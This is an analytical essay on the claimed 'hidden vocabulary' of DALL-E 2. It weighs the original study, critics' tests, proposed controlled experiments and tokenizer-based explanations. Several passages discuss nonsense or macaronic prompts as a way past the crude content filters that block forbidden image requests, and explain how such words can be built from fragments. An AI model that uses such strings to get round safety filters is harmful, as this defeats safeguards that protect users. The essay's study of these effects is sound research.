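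A blind test would avoid both problems. A researcher could take 20 captions, copy one string of text from a picture made for each, and generate new pictures from the strings. Someone who had not seen the original pictures would then try to match each set of new pictures to its caption. Guessing would give one correct match on average, so twelve would be strong evidence that the drawn text carries information about its caption.

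Even a real match might have an ordinary explanation. Liu and colleagues looked at 100 pictures from Laion-400M, a public set of captioned images. About 71 per cent contained text, and about 60 per cent showed some correspondence between the text and the caption. OpenAI has not published DALL-E 2's training data, but if it was similar, the program would have learned to draw letters related to the caption, even if it spelled badly. "Vicootes" could then be a failed attempt at "vegetables", since both words start with "v" and end with "es". If the misspelling kept enough of the original word, typing it in could produce pictures of vegetables.

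This explanation doesn't obviously cover "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which resembles no word in the caption. Daras and Dimakis also considered whether their strings were misspelled words from other languages, but found no examples. Others proposed that parts of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" resemble the Latin names of birds, which would explain the pictures of birds but not why the string appeared in a picture of farmers.

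The published training method also gives no reason to expect a private vocabulary. The Facebook bots trained on conversations with each other, so one bot's odd wording could affect what the other learned. DALL-E 2 learned from existing pictures and captions, and the method described by Ramesh and colleagues never feeds text from the program's own drawings back in as a prompt. That training would not have favoured drawn words that also worked as prompts, so any link between drawn words and prompts must have been a by-product of learning from captioned pictures. This conclusion is less certain for the version the public used, which had a modified architecture, a larger dataset and a longer training run than the one in the paper.

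### Do the words combine?

The main evidence that the nonsense words can be combined is one prompt, "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons". Some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs, but the paper doesn't give the number, so the success rate is unknown.

Birds eating bugs are also a poor test case, because "eating" is an English word and birds commonly eat insects. DALL-E 2 might have drawn a bird with an insect in its beak for "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating" followed by any nonsense, and the paper doesn't report trying this. If "Apoploe vesrreaitais" can itself produce flying insects, as the style prompts suggest, a bug in the picture may not come from the second phrase.

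DALL-E 2 was unreliable at combining even ordinary words. Ramesh and colleagues found that it struggled with "a red cube on top of a blue cube", often mixing up the cubes' colours. They suspect that a CLIP embedding doesn't record which property belongs to which object. Marcus and colleagues tried fourteen demanding captions. DALL-E 2 produced at least one fully correct picture for five of them, but never got all ten pictures right for any caption. It was particularly weak at relationships between objects. The fact that the nonsense words combined only some of the time therefore doesn't count against the claim that they have meanings. But since DALL-E 2 often fails to represent who does what to whom, it may also draw birds eating bugs simply because both are present and they usually appear together that way.

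Replacing one part at a time would be more informative. "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Vicootes" should give birds eating vegetables, and swapping the two nonsense phrases in the original prompt should give bugs eating birds. DALL-E 2 might fail at this in plain English too, so each nonsense prompt would need to be compared with an English equivalent. If the nonsense prompts did about as well as the English ones over many such pairs, that would show that the nonsense words combine about as well as English words do in DALL-E 2.

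The style prompts are a partial test of the same kind, because they put the bird string in new contexts. "Painting of Apoploe vesrreaitais" gave a painting of a bird, and a request for a cartoon version gave cartoon birds. A random string would be unlikely to keep producing the same subject. But in other styles flying insects appeared, and Daras and Dimakis then broadened the meaning to "something that flies". This may be correct, but they arrived at it after seeing the pictures, so the same pictures can't confirm it. Further prompts could test it, for instance by showing whether bats and aeroplanes also appear.

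### The conjecture about CLIP

Daras and Dimakis acknowledge many of these limits. They call their study "very preliminary", say robust prompts are hard to find, and describe the origin of many of the words as confusing. Their explanation, mentioned earlier, is that the strings are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, with embeddings close to those of words such as "bird".

A common measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity:

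cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity between two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Someone with access to DALL-E 2's version of CLIP could calculate the similarity between the nonsense string and "bird", then compare it with the similarity to "boat", "bread" and a few thousand other words. They would also need to test other nonsense strings, because a value of 0.6 means little if most gibberish scores the same. Daras and Dimakis could not do this because they had access only to the finished pictures.

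The design of DALL-E 2 makes their conjecture plausible. Ramesh and colleagues found that the decoder drew reasonable pictures even when they skipped the prior and gave it CLIP's text embedding directly. A string whose embedding is near that of "bird" should therefore tend to produce birds. But the caption also enters the prior and the decoder through other text encoders, so the string may have affected the pictures through those as well.

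Daras and Dimakis ask whether Google's Imagen, which used a text encoder trained only on text instead of CLIP, has a similar hidden vocabulary, but they don't report any tests on Imagen. If the same strings had produced pictures of birds and vegetables there too, a peculiarity of CLIP could not have been the whole explanation.

The conjecture that the strings are adversarial inputs does not fit well with the word "vocabulary" in the paper's title, because an adversarial input need not belong to any system of words. The conjecture would explain why a string produces pictures of birds, but not why the string should appear in a relevant picture or combine with other strings.

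It would still be enough to cause the security problem that Daras and Dimakis describe, in which nonsense prompts get past filters that block forbidden requests. The filter at the time seems to have been fairly crude. Marcus and colleagues could not request a donkey and an octopus playing tug-of-war, apparently because the caption contained the letters "war". A filter of that kind would not block a nonsense word that produced violent pictures. Daras and Dimakis reported only harmless examples, but they argue that even a few unpredictable prompts are a concern in a system that people rely on.

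## What happened when the nonsense prompts were varied

If "Apoploe vesrreaitais" means birds to DALL-E 2, adding "cartoon", "painting" or "3D render" to the prompt should change the picture's style but still produce birds.

Benjamin Hilton varied the prompts on May 31, 2022, the day Daras announced on Twitter that DALL-E 2 had a secret language. Hilton entered the published strings again, with and without specifying a style. He also made his own whale picture and copied some of its text, "Evve waeles".

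| Prompt | Proposed meaning | What Hilton got |
|---|---|---|
| Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | Bugs or pests | Assorted animals |
| The same phrase with "3D render" | Bugs or pests | Sea-related things |
| The same phrase with "cartoons" | Bugs or pests | Grandmothers |
| Apoploe vesrreaitais | Birds | Birds |
| The same phrase with a style | Birds | Insects |
| Vicootes, with the prompt varied | Vegetables | No vegetables |
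| Evve waeles | None proposed | A dessert, footballers, animals and a kettle |

The bugs phrase did worst. Daras and Dimakis had estimated that it produced bugs about half the time. If adding a style didn't change that rate, a set of ten pictures would contain no bugs only about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰), and a set of four about once in 16. The grandmothers are also a consistent subject, like the birds. This suggests that the whole prompt determined what DALL-E 2 drew, and that the nonsense phrase added no fixed meaning of its own.

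"Evve waeles" looks like a misspelling of "whales", but the pictures it produced had no common subject. One showed a dessert, which could loosely count as a match because the whales in the original experiment were talking about food, but the results from one string are weak evidence either way.

Hilton, the main critic of the claim, had a best guess that the published results were due to chance, according to Analytics India Magazine's *When AI has a secret language*. But he reproduced the best-known one. HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* reports that he found it "definitely weird" that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" gave birds every time and thought there was "for sure something to this".

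### The authors' results and their reply

Daras and Dimakis had also tested styles, and their results partly disagree with Hilton's. Their cartoon prompt produced birds, whereas Hilton got insects after adding a style. But some of their other styles also produced insects, which narrows the disagreement. The choice of styles and the position of the nonsense words in the prompt may explain the rest. Neither side published success rates for each style, so it is unknown how often prompts with an added style still produced birds.

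Daras replied to Hilton and other critics in another Twitter thread, which HotHardware quotes. He wrote that the vocabulary seemed robust in "easy and sometimes neutral prompts but not in hard ones", and that "vicootes" meant vegetables in some contexts but not in others. He suggested that the program might have low confidence in such strings, so small changes would push it in random directions.

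That may be a good description of what happened, but it weakens the claim about meaning. The meaning of an English word like "bat" also depends on context, but adding "3D render" doesn't turn a word for bugs into a word for sea creatures. Daras also gave no way to tell an easy prompt from a hard one before seeing the pictures, so any failure can be blamed on a hard prompt.

He also returned to the paper's security argument, saying that unpredictable behaviour in even one case out of ten would be a serious problem. This is reasonable, since an attacker can try again, but a string that works one time in ten hardly functions as a word.

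The authors also revised the paper, adding a section on limitations and replacing "secret language" in the title with "hidden vocabulary". In the acknowledgements, they thanked people on Twitter for constructive feedback, including Rachael Tatman, a language technology educator. The new title no longer suggests grammar, which the evidence supported least. It doesn't fully address Hilton's criticism, though, because the words in a vocabulary also need stable meanings, and his tests called those into question. A workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, later published the paper under the new title.

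### Bach's argument that any string leads somewhere

On the same day, the AI researcher Joscha Bach offered an explanation that fits both the birds and the grandmothers. Bach (2022) wrote that the bird result was "not a hoax", but that its connection to the text in DALL-E 2's pictures was spurious. In his view, the program pieces letters together without being able to spell, so the text comes out different every time. DALL-E 2 can compute a picture for any string, though, and a random string can happen to lie in a region of the embedding space that consistently gives one kind of picture.

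Several observations support the first half of this argument. Hilton's whale picture contained different text from Daras and Dimakis's. When Daras and Dimakis repeated the farmers caption, they got a new phrase, the one they linked with bugs. A program with a word for vegetables might be expected to write that word again. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025) shows a simpler case, the output of a diffusion model trained on pictures of common English words. The model drew a few real words, such as "seven", but also "profesing", "pubility" and "conglounment". These look like pieces of English words joined in the wrong way, so no private vocabulary is needed to explain them.

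"Random" is a little too strong. Bach wrote that the strings are somewhat similar to what was requested in the prompt, and "waeles" is an example. The text in a picture can be related to the prompt without being a word that DALL-E 2 uses again.

For the second half, the best evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator with published weights that also uses a CLIP text encoder. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, made 1,000 random pairs of nouns and mixed the two embeddings in each pair:

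e = r · e_A + (1 − r) · e_B

Each mixture combined e_A and e_B, the embeddings of prompts for two nouns, with r as the share of noun A. The researchers generated ten pictures from each mixture and counted a concept as present if an automatic check detected it in at least two of them. At the midpoint (r = 0.5), concept A was present for 95 per cent of the pairs and concept B for 91 per cent. For 62 per cent of the pairs, at least two pictures showed both concepts together, such as a calf in a cave. So a point between two concepts still tends to give recognisable pictures, even though it may not correspond to any English word.

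The same experiment shows how a small shift can change the subject. When the share of noun A fell from 0.5 to 0.3, concept A was present for only 41 per cent of the pairs. If a nonsense string lies between several concepts, adding "cartoons" could shift the prompt enough to replace one subject with another. That would fit both Hilton's results and Daras's remark about small changes. This is only an analogy, because Matsuhira and colleagues mixed the embeddings of real words in a different program.

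Bach's account of the drawing process is less accurate. He describes a search that starts with noise and moves towards the picture that best matches the text. The published method doesn't search for a best match, but his argument doesn't depend on this detail, since either process produces a picture for every string.

### An informal comparison with other nonsense

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, tested a nonsense string that didn't come from DALL-E 2, which Daras and Dimakis had not reported doing. In her post *Reading tea leaves*, she describes entering "wltlttf", a paint colour name produced by an early neural network. DALL-E 2 returned a set of crisp, identifiable images. She concluded that clear pictures alone can't distinguish the text DALL-E 2 draws from random text.

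She also tested text from DALL-E 2's own pictures:

- "Te at Ecnge", from a picture of a message in tea leaves, gave cups of tea, tea plants and a stork. In another attempt, the messages in the leaves led to energy drinks or plates of food.
- "Crammmuts" and "Hamarkys", from pictures of marshmallow shapes in a breakfast cereal, gave food, often in bowls.
- "Cnlomeno", the label of a snail in a list of common mammals, gave food in bowls and grand architecture.
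- "Callmas", the label of a pigeon in the same list, gave snails, pine cones and walnuts.

Food appears in several of these results, including one where the caption was about mammals. If DALL-E 2 often drew food for nonsense, the cereal strings matched their captions partly because the captions were about food. This would also weaken two of the best matches in the original paper, which were for vegetables and seafood. Shane's examples are too few to establish how common food was.

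Shane called her experiments anything but systematic, but she guessed that the text in DALL-E 2's pictures was not random, because some of it matched the original prompt in garbled form. "Te at Ecnge" contains the word "tea" with a space in it, so the first pictures made from that phrase may show only that DALL-E 2 could handle misspellings.

Similarly, Millière (2022) wrote in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* that most of the text drawn in images did not seem reliably linked to any visual concept when used as a prompt. He thought even "Apoploe vesrreaitais" might be less robust than a real word such as "bird".

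### Deleted letters and failed combinations

Aaron Snoswell of Queensland University of Technology wrote in The Conversation, in an article that ScienceAlert (2022) reprinted, that removing single letters from the nonsense words seemed to corrupt the pictures "in very specific ways". He also noted that the words didn't necessarily combine into coherent pictures, which he would expect them to do if there were a language underneath. He warned that people had hand-picked the pictures in circulation. He concluded that DALL-E 2 probably had no secret language and that "vocabulary" might be a more accurate term, though nobody could be sure.

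The two observations support different explanations. If a string's effect were an accident of the whole string, deleting a letter should often produce an unrelated picture. Specific damage to the picture would suggest that parts of the string contribute separately, much as the middle of "sturnibax" could change without removing the link to starlings. Snoswell gives no examples, so it is hard to tell how regular the damage was. The way DALL-E 2 splits words into tokens may explain these effects, as the next section discusses.

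The failed combinations are weaker evidence against a vocabulary because DALL-E 2 also had trouble with English words, and not only in mixing up which cube was red. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022), Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg show that it often used one word for two purposes at once. They wrote 17 prompts, each containing a word with two senses, and generated 12 pictures per prompt. "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced both the animal and a baseball bat in 11 of the 12. Across all 17 prompts, both senses appeared in 80.3 per cent of the pictures.

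Properties also spread from one object to another. DALL-E 2 drew a golden fish in all 12 pictures for "a fish and a gold ingot" and in none for "a fish and an ingot", a control prompt used to check whether it would draw golden fish anyway. Across six such pairs of prompts, Rassin and colleagues found the shared property in 97.2 per cent of the pictures for the main prompts and 15.2 per cent for the controls.

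These results don't account for every failed combination. Marcus and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 almost always showed all the objects when a caption named only two or three. A fair test would therefore ask for "Apoploe vesrreaitais and Vicootes" and check whether birds and vegetables both appear, without requiring the two to interact.

The images for English words also changed with context. "Fan" alone usually produced a cooling device, but "a fan at a hot sports event" produced both the device and a sports supporter. Both are established senses of the word, whereas nobody has suggested a sense that covers the insects, sea creatures and grandmothers produced by the nonsense phrase said to mean "bugs".

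### What the critics didn't test

Hilton's tests also have gaps. He posted only a few pictures, and people can choose failures as well as successes. Someone who tries enough styles will probably find one that breaks a prompt. Hilton also didn't publish the same tests with real words, so his results alone can't show that "bird" would have done better than "Apoploe vesrreaitais".

Marcus and colleagues unintentionally ran a small test of how rewording a prompt changes the pictures. They asked for a couple in formal evening wear caught in a heavy downpour with no umbrellas. All ten pictures showed a couple in formal dress in the rain, though two included an umbrella. OpenAI's rules prevented them from publishing the pictures, which looked like photographs of people who might be recognisable, so they added "An oil painting of" to the caption. All ten new pictures showed the same subject in the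 new style, and the only errors were with the umbrellas in five of them.

Published examples showed DALL-E 2 reliably following instructions about style, so real words would probably have passed Hilton's test. That makes the nonsense words' failures stronger evidence that they don't work like real words. The evidence is still indirect, since one caption about a couple isn't a systematic test of single words.

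The same caption also shows how much sets of ten can vary. When Marcus and colleagues reran the oil-painting version with almost certainly the same wording, two of the ten pictures were correct, compared with five before. A difference of that size can easily arise by chance. Small sets are enough to show that a subject has disappeared entirely, but not whether it has become somewhat less common.

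### How easily a search finds a consistent string

Repeated attempts make it easier to find consistent strings, as well as apparent matches with a caption. Suppose, for illustration, that one random string in ten gives pictures with a consistent theme. Someone who tries 20 strings then has about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one, and finds two on average. If a researcher published only those two, the report that they worked would be true, but readers who didn't know about the other 18 might think DALL-E 2 had been writing in its own vocabulary.

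The two strings would still be consistent, but that would not show that the text in the pictures was special, because random strings from any source would have produced similar results.

Whether one in ten is realistic depends on the program and on how strictly one defines consistency. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) gives figures for an older version of Stable Diffusion. Fraser entered 354 strings in the form "a ___" and generated 16 pictures for each, 5,664 in all. He then used CLIP to find each picture's nearest neighbour, the most similar other picture in the whole collection. A string's purity is the share of its 16 pictures whose nearest neighbour came from the same string.

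| Strings | Number | Average purity | Strings with perfect purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense built from suggestive English sounds, such as "crashax" | 200 | 37% | 7 |
| Random pronounceable nonsense, such as "diwoz" | 100 | 21% | 2 |
| Unpronounceable consonants, such as "nkblq" | 50 | 14% | 1 |
| Words with known associations, such as "mushroom" | 4 | 67% | 1 |

If the pictures were unrelated to their strings, purity would average about 0.3 per cent, since only 15 of the other 5,663 pictures come from the same string. The average for random nonsense was far higher, which supports Bach's claim that random strings can lead to consistent pictures. But half of the pronounceable random strings had a purity of about 6 per cent or less, so a minority accounted for most of the average.

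Of the 150 strings in the two random groups, three had perfect purity, a rate of 2 per cent. Two of the three have real meanings. "Gopis" are milkmaids in Hindu tradition, and "Coxen" is part of the name of an Australian parrot. At that rate, someone trying 20 strings would have about a 33 per cent chance of finding at least one with perfect purity, and would need to try 35 for an even chance.

Perfect purity is a demanding standard, and of the four familiar words, only "mushroom" met it. A looser standard, such as "mostly birds", would give a higher rate. The figures come from a different program, so they are not direct evidence about DALL-E 2, but they suggest that a long search through random strings would find some that work very well.

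### What an adequate test would require

Fraser generated a fixed number of pictures for every string and compared groups of strings, neither of which the 2022 tests did. But he used only one form of prompt, so his experiment measures whether a string gives consistent pictures, not whether they keep the same subject when the prompt asks for a different style. A test of meaning would have to combine his controls with Hilton's varied prompts.

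The researchers would choose the captions and copy out the text from the pictures before entering any of it as a prompt. They would test every readable string, including those that later failed. They would compare this text with invented nonsense and with real words, including rare ones, and check the invented strings for accidental meanings, as Fraser did with "gopis".

The invented strings would have to resemble the copied ones in more than length. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) shows why, using tests of whether a model can tell real words from invented ones. In one existing set of 17,706 pairs, the invented words matched the real ones on two-sound sequences but not on three-sound sequences. A simple model that used only the frequencies of three-sound sequences, and had no vocabulary, favoured the real word 70.3 per cent of the time. Similarly,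 if the copied text contained more Latin-looking endings than the invented text, it might produce more images of animals for that reason alone.

The researchers would then use each string alone, in several styles and settings, and together with a second string. They would need many pictures for each prompt. If the true rate is near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 pictures and 10 with 100.

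They would also test each string's apparent meaning on fresh pictures. A simple measure of robustness is the share of the subject that survives:

K = (rate of the subject with a style) / (rate of the subject without one)

Suppose a copied string produces birds in 90 of 100 new pictures on its own, and in 36 of 100 when the prompt also names a style. Its K, the second count divided by the first, is 36/90 = 0.4. If "bird" goes from 98 to 96, its K is about 0.98, so the copied string is much less robust than the English word. If invented strings that also produce a consistent subject on their own have an average K of 0.4, the copied string is no more robust than other nonsense.

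The people judging what a picture shows should not know which string produced it, because judges who know the supposed meaning are likely to look for it. According to Analytics India Magazine, Tatman thought the paper was a helpful reminder of how easily people see things in a "language-y" way. An automatic check would be faster. Matsuhira and colleagues set theirs by comparing 10,000 pictures paired with their own prompts against the same pictures paired with unrelated prompts. But their check uses CLIP, and an image generator built on CLIP may make the same mistakes, so human judges should verify a sample.

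The researchers should also choose how to analyse the results before they see any. *What does Kiki look like?* (2024) tested whether image-and-text models link nonsense words such as "kiki" with spiky shapes, as people tend to do. For CLIP and GPT-4o, the answer depended on how the experimenters tested the effect and analysed the results. A test of DALL-E 2's words would leave at least as much room to pick a favourable answer, because the researchers could choose among several styles, subjects and ways of counting.

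The strings copied from the program's pictures could fairly be called a "vocabulary" if they kept producing the same subjects about as reliably as English words did, and if they matched their original captions more often than invented strings did. If invented strings kept their subjects just as reliably, the program would have learned associations for nonsense in general, and the text in its pictures would not be special. If both kinds of nonsense lost their subjects as soon as a style was added to the prompt, while English words kept theirs, the strings would not be words, though they might still be useful to an attacker.

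## How the tokenizer can link a nonsense word to birds

The training captions probably never contained "Apoploe vesrreaitais", but the tokenizer could explain how the model came to link the string with birds. It splits an unfamiliar word into fragments that also occur in real words, and the model learned associations for those words from its training data. If enough of them are names of birds, the nonsense word could lead the model to generate birds.

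### Merging letters into tokens

Byte-pair encoding began as a method of compressing data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for translation programs, which typically had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle the rest. Their algorithm builds a vocabulary in four steps:

1. Split every word in the training text into single characters, and add a marker (written here as ·) for the end of the word.
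2. Count each pair of neighbouring symbols across the whole text.
3. Join the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and add that symbol to the vocabulary.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a chosen number of merges.

The paper includes a short program with a toy text in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. In the first round, "e" is followed by "s" nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". Two other pairs also occur nine times, and in the table, ties are assumed to go to the pair counted first.

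| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

The vocabulary started with ten letters and the end marker, and each merge adds one symbol, so it now has 16. Three more merges would turn "newest" into a single symbol, while the rarer "lower" would still be split.

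The tokenizer cuts up a new word by splitting it into characters and applying the merges in the order it learned them. "Lowest" never occurs in the toy text, but it becomes "low" and "est·", two pieces that do. Here the pieces also make sense, since "low" carries the main meaning and "est" marks a superlative. But the algorithm only counts letters, so it also cuts "nest" into "n" and "est·", even though "nest" is not a superlative.

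Word pieces help a translation program because many rare words are built from familiar parts. Sennrich and colleagues looked at 100 rare words from German text, including 56 compounds and 21 names, and judged that most could be translated through smaller units. In translation from English into German, one version of their system scored 41.8 per cent on rare words, compared with 36.8 per cent for a system that looked them up in a dictionary. On words that had never occurred in the training text, the dictionary system did better, by 36.8 to 33.6 per cent. So a network can use the pieces of a rare word, but less reliably when the whole word is new to it, as a nonsense word always is.

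### How a fragment acquires an association

CLIP's tokenizer works the same way on a much larger scale. The copy of its code in Towhee, a software library, starts with 256 symbols, each in an ordinary and a word-final version, and adds 48,894 merges, for a total of just over 49,000 tokens.

The tokenizer splits some words unexpectedly. In the *CLIP Byte Pair Encoding JavaScript Port*, a version of the tokenizer for web programmers, "magnificent" is token 10724, while "magnificently" becomes tokens 9725 and 2922. The adverb doesn't contain the adjective's token, so CLIP has to learn from captions that the two are related. The tokenizer also ignores capitalization, so "Apoploe" and "apoploe" are the same prompt.

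When CLIP's tokenizer breaks up a word, the sequence of fragments still identifies the word, and a network can learn what that sequence means if it occurs often enough. *The Market in the Model* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that such words lose their specificity. But when a word is new to the network, it has only the fragments and what it has learned about them from other words.

The encoder learns this link when training brings the embeddings of pictures and their captions closer together. Suppose a photograph of a swift has the caption "Apodidae in flight", which uses the scientific name of the swift family. Training on this pair adjusts the embeddings of the fragments of "Apodidae", along with the encoder's other weights. After enough captions of this kind, the fragments can move a prompt's embedding towards those of bird pictures even when the rest of the name is missing.

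Only words that the tokenizer splits can affect a fragment in this way. If "apocalypse" is common enough to have its own token, captions containing the word don't change the embedding of the fragment "apo". So a fragment could be tied more closely to rare words, including scientific names, than its spelling suggests.

### Swifts and weavers in "Apoploe"

*DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary* gives "apo", "plo" and "e" as the likely tokens of "apoploe". Millière notes that the first two tokens also occur in the names of two bird families, "apo" in Apodidae (swifts) and "plo" in Ploceidae (weavers). Snoswell made a similar comparison in the article that ScienceAlert reprinted, but he mentioned only the swifts and relied on the resemblance between the words.

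Two such fragments together can indicate birds more clearly than either one alone, because each probably has other associations that the other doesn't share. Suppose "apo" has an association of 0.6 with birds and 0.5 with saints (from "apostolic"), while "plo" has 0.5 with birds and 0.5 with charts (from "plotted"). If the encoder simply averaged them, the result would be 0.55 for birds and 0.25 each for saints and charts. Birds would be the strongest association by a clear margin, although neither fragment points mainly to birds. CLIP's encoder doesn't take a simple average, since the effect of each token depends on the tokens around it, but associations that several fragments share could reinforce each other in a similar way.

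The tokenizer may also explain Snoswell's observation about deleted letters. Deleting the "o" from "lowest" makes the toy tokenizer produce "l", "w" and "est·", so the piece "low" is lost. Deleting the "s" makes it produce "low", "e", "t" and the end marker, so the ending "est·" is lost. Similarly, deleting a letter from "apoploe" might remove one link with birds and leave the other intact.

This explanation would also account for "Apoploe vesrreaitars", the variant spelling on Daras and Dimakis's web page. The algorithm never merges across a word boundary, so a changed letter in the second word can't affect "apo" or "plo". If the page's spelling is not a typing error, one would still expect it to produce birds.

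The second word, "Vesrreaitais", is longer than "Apoploe", and its fragments also affect the embedding. They might strengthen the link with birds, have no effect on it or shift the prompt towards something else. A complete explanation would have to account for both words.

### Building new words from known pieces

If fragments of bird names can make a nonsense word produce birds, someone should be able to design such a word in advance. A Twitter user called rapha tried this with fish on June 3, 2022, three days after Daras's announcement. Rapha took the names of two groups of fish from Wikipedia, Placodermi and Actinopterygii, and entered "placoactin knunfidg". DALL-E 2 consistently drew fish, according to the post, which ScienceAlert reproduces. Rapha concluded that the secret language was "mostly tokenizer effects".

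The first word joins the beginnings of the two names. The second has no obvious connection with either, so the fish probably came from the first. But the post mentions no test of "knunfidg" alone, or of other Latin-looking words. A comparison would have been useful because DALL-E 2 sometimes drew sea creatures for nonsense unrelated to fish, as when Hilton added "3D render" to the bugs phrase.

Millière developed the idea into two methods. In one, which he calls macaronic prompting, he joined parts of words that mean the same thing in different languages. "Uccoisegeljaros" combines pieces of the Italian *uccelli*, the French *oiseaux*, the German *Vögel* and the Spanish *pájaros*, which all mean "birds", and DALL-E 2 drew birds for it. It drew butterflies for "Farpapmaripterling", which combines pieces of *farfalla*, *papillon*, *mariposa* and *Schmetterling*, the words for "butterfly" in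 the same four languages.

These words are better evidence than the strings copied from pictures, because their intended meanings were fixed in advance. If "uccoisegeljaros" had produced a picture of a teapot, that would have counted as a failure, whereas Daras and Dimakis could adjust the meaning of their phrase to fit the pictures.

Millière's invented words are less direct evidence about individual tokens, because the tokenizer may not split them where he joined the pieces. "Uccoisegeljaros", for example, contains the English words "gel" and "jar", either of which could become a separate token. If one did, the encoder would have to derive the association with birds from the surrounding fragments or from the sequence as a whole. The result shows that parts of real words can carry an association into an invented one, but not which tokens are responsible.

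CLIP can connect *pájaros* with birds only if its training captions included that word or related ones. Snoswell considered this likely for DALL-E 2, since its training data came from the internet and included many non-English words.

Millière's other method, evocative prompting, relies on the general form of a word. DALL-E 2 drew organisms when he gave it invented names that looked like Latin species names, and it drew fitting towns when he gave it invented place names in the style of a particular language. Such names need not contain part of any specific animal's or town's name. Endings such as "-idae" occur in the names of many animal families, so they may indicate an animal without indicating which one.

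Combining the two methods can evoke something more specific. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" may be an accidental example. It has two words, like the Latin name of a species, which might suggest an animal, and "apo" and "plo" could then narrow that down to a bird. The bugs phrase, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", may have only a general resemblance to Latin species names. That would fit the mixture of bugs and other animals that Daras and Dimakis got. It might also be why the subject changed so completely when Hilton added a style, since a vague association should be easier to override.

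### Successes and failures of the explanation

The main advantage of the tokenizer explanation is that it predicts which new nonsense words will work. Someone who wants a word for beetles can join parts of the names of beetle families and see whether DALL-E 2 draws beetles. The secret language idea provides no such method, so researchers who accept it would look for more text in the program's pictures instead. It also doesn't explain why a word that a person made up from Italian and Spanish would work too.

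The tokenizer explanation is also compatible with much of Bach's argument about random strings. It explains why a particular string lies in one region of the embedding space and not another. The two accounts differ on how random that placement is. If the fragments matter, someone working from a list of bird names should find nonsense words that produce birds much more often than someone typing at random.

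"Farpapmaripterling" gave butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini, a smaller program that anyone could use. This is consistent with the explanation, because a different program may cut the word differently and may have learned other associations for its parts. Predicting what a word will produce in a particular program therefore requires some idea of its tokenizer and training captions, as well as knowing the word for butterfly in four languages.

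"Vicootes" is harder to explain, even as a misspelling of "vegetables". If "magnificent" has its own token, "vegetables" almost certainly does too, so the two words would share no tokens. CLIP would have had to learn the link from misspelled captions, or from the names of particular vegetables that contain the same fragments as "vicootes", though nobody has identified such names.

Other misspellings gave mixed results. Hilton's "Evve waeles" produced no whales, which makes sense if "whales" is a single token, but Shane's "Te at Ecnge" did produce tea. CLIP must be able to recover some misspelled words, perhaps because people make the same mistakes in captions.

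For the bugs phrase, a Twitter user suggested that its fragments might be related to bugs in half of their occurrences in the training data and to other animals in the rest. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* lists this among the hypotheses. The hypothesis is not strong as it stands, because it includes no examples of bugs whose names contain the fragments. It could also have been adjusted to fit a different result, such as bugs in a fifth of the pictures.

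A single phrase could in principle produce a mixture of subjects. Matsuhira and colleagues mixed pairs of nouns in equal parts and examined ten pictures for each pair. For 86 per cent of the pairs, each subject appeared in at least two of the ten pictures, though not necessarily the same ones. A phrase whose embedding lay between bugs and other animals could therefore produce bugs in some pictures and other animals in others. The proportion would depend on the embedding's position and on the random noise from which each picture started, so it needn't match the proportion in the captions.

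Millière offers the shared tokens as a possible, partial explanation. Snoswell also thought inspecting the tokens could be important for understanding the gibberish, but he didn't consider any of the available explanations complete. Outsiders could see how CLIP's tokenizer split a word and what DALL-E 2 drew, but they couldn't see whether "apo" had moved the embedding towards birds.

### Evidence from open models

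For this explanation to hold, the fragments must place the nonsense word near a concept, and a word in that position must produce pictures of the concept. Researchers can examine both steps in models with published weights.

Work with Stable Diffusion gives the second link good support. Matsuhira and colleagues mixed embeddings as part of their work on a program that draws what an invented word might suggest to people, who tend to connect such a word with real words that sound similar. For example, a word pronounced roughly like both "calf" and "cave" should produce a calf in a cave. The method replaces CLIP's usual text encoder with one trained to place an invented word among similar-sounding real words, and Stable Diffusion then draws the result. So the position of a word's embedding can determine the picture even when the word has no accepted meaning.

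The researchers gave their encoder information about pronunciation, but CLIP's usual encoder works from tokens, which reflect spelling. An invented word that sounds like "calf" and "cave" may not share a token with either. The result is therefore not evidence that the usual encoder places words in the same way.

*Kiki or Bouba?* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) provides evidence for the first link. It tested invented words on open versions of CLIP and on Stable Diffusion. Some words had sounds that people associate with sharp shapes, as in "kiki", and others had sounds they associate with round shapes, as in "bouba". The sharp-sounding words produced angular objects more often, and the round-sounding words produced rounded ones. Some invented words that resembled English words also produced pictures of the objects those English words name.

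The second result is closer to the case of "Apoploe", but it is only a set of examples. Alper and Averbuch-Elor found the corresponding English words with an automatic search for words that had a similar spelling and matched the picture well. Such a search can find some pairs by coincidence, because it uses the picture to choose the word. A stronger test would choose the English word from the spelling alone and then check whether it matches the picture.

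The result for sharp and round sounds is also disputed, since *What does Kiki look like?* partly contradicts it. The paper reports mixed results for CLIP, and the effect seemed to be absent in two other models, BLIP2 and ViLT. CLIP still matched people's preferences best of the models tested.

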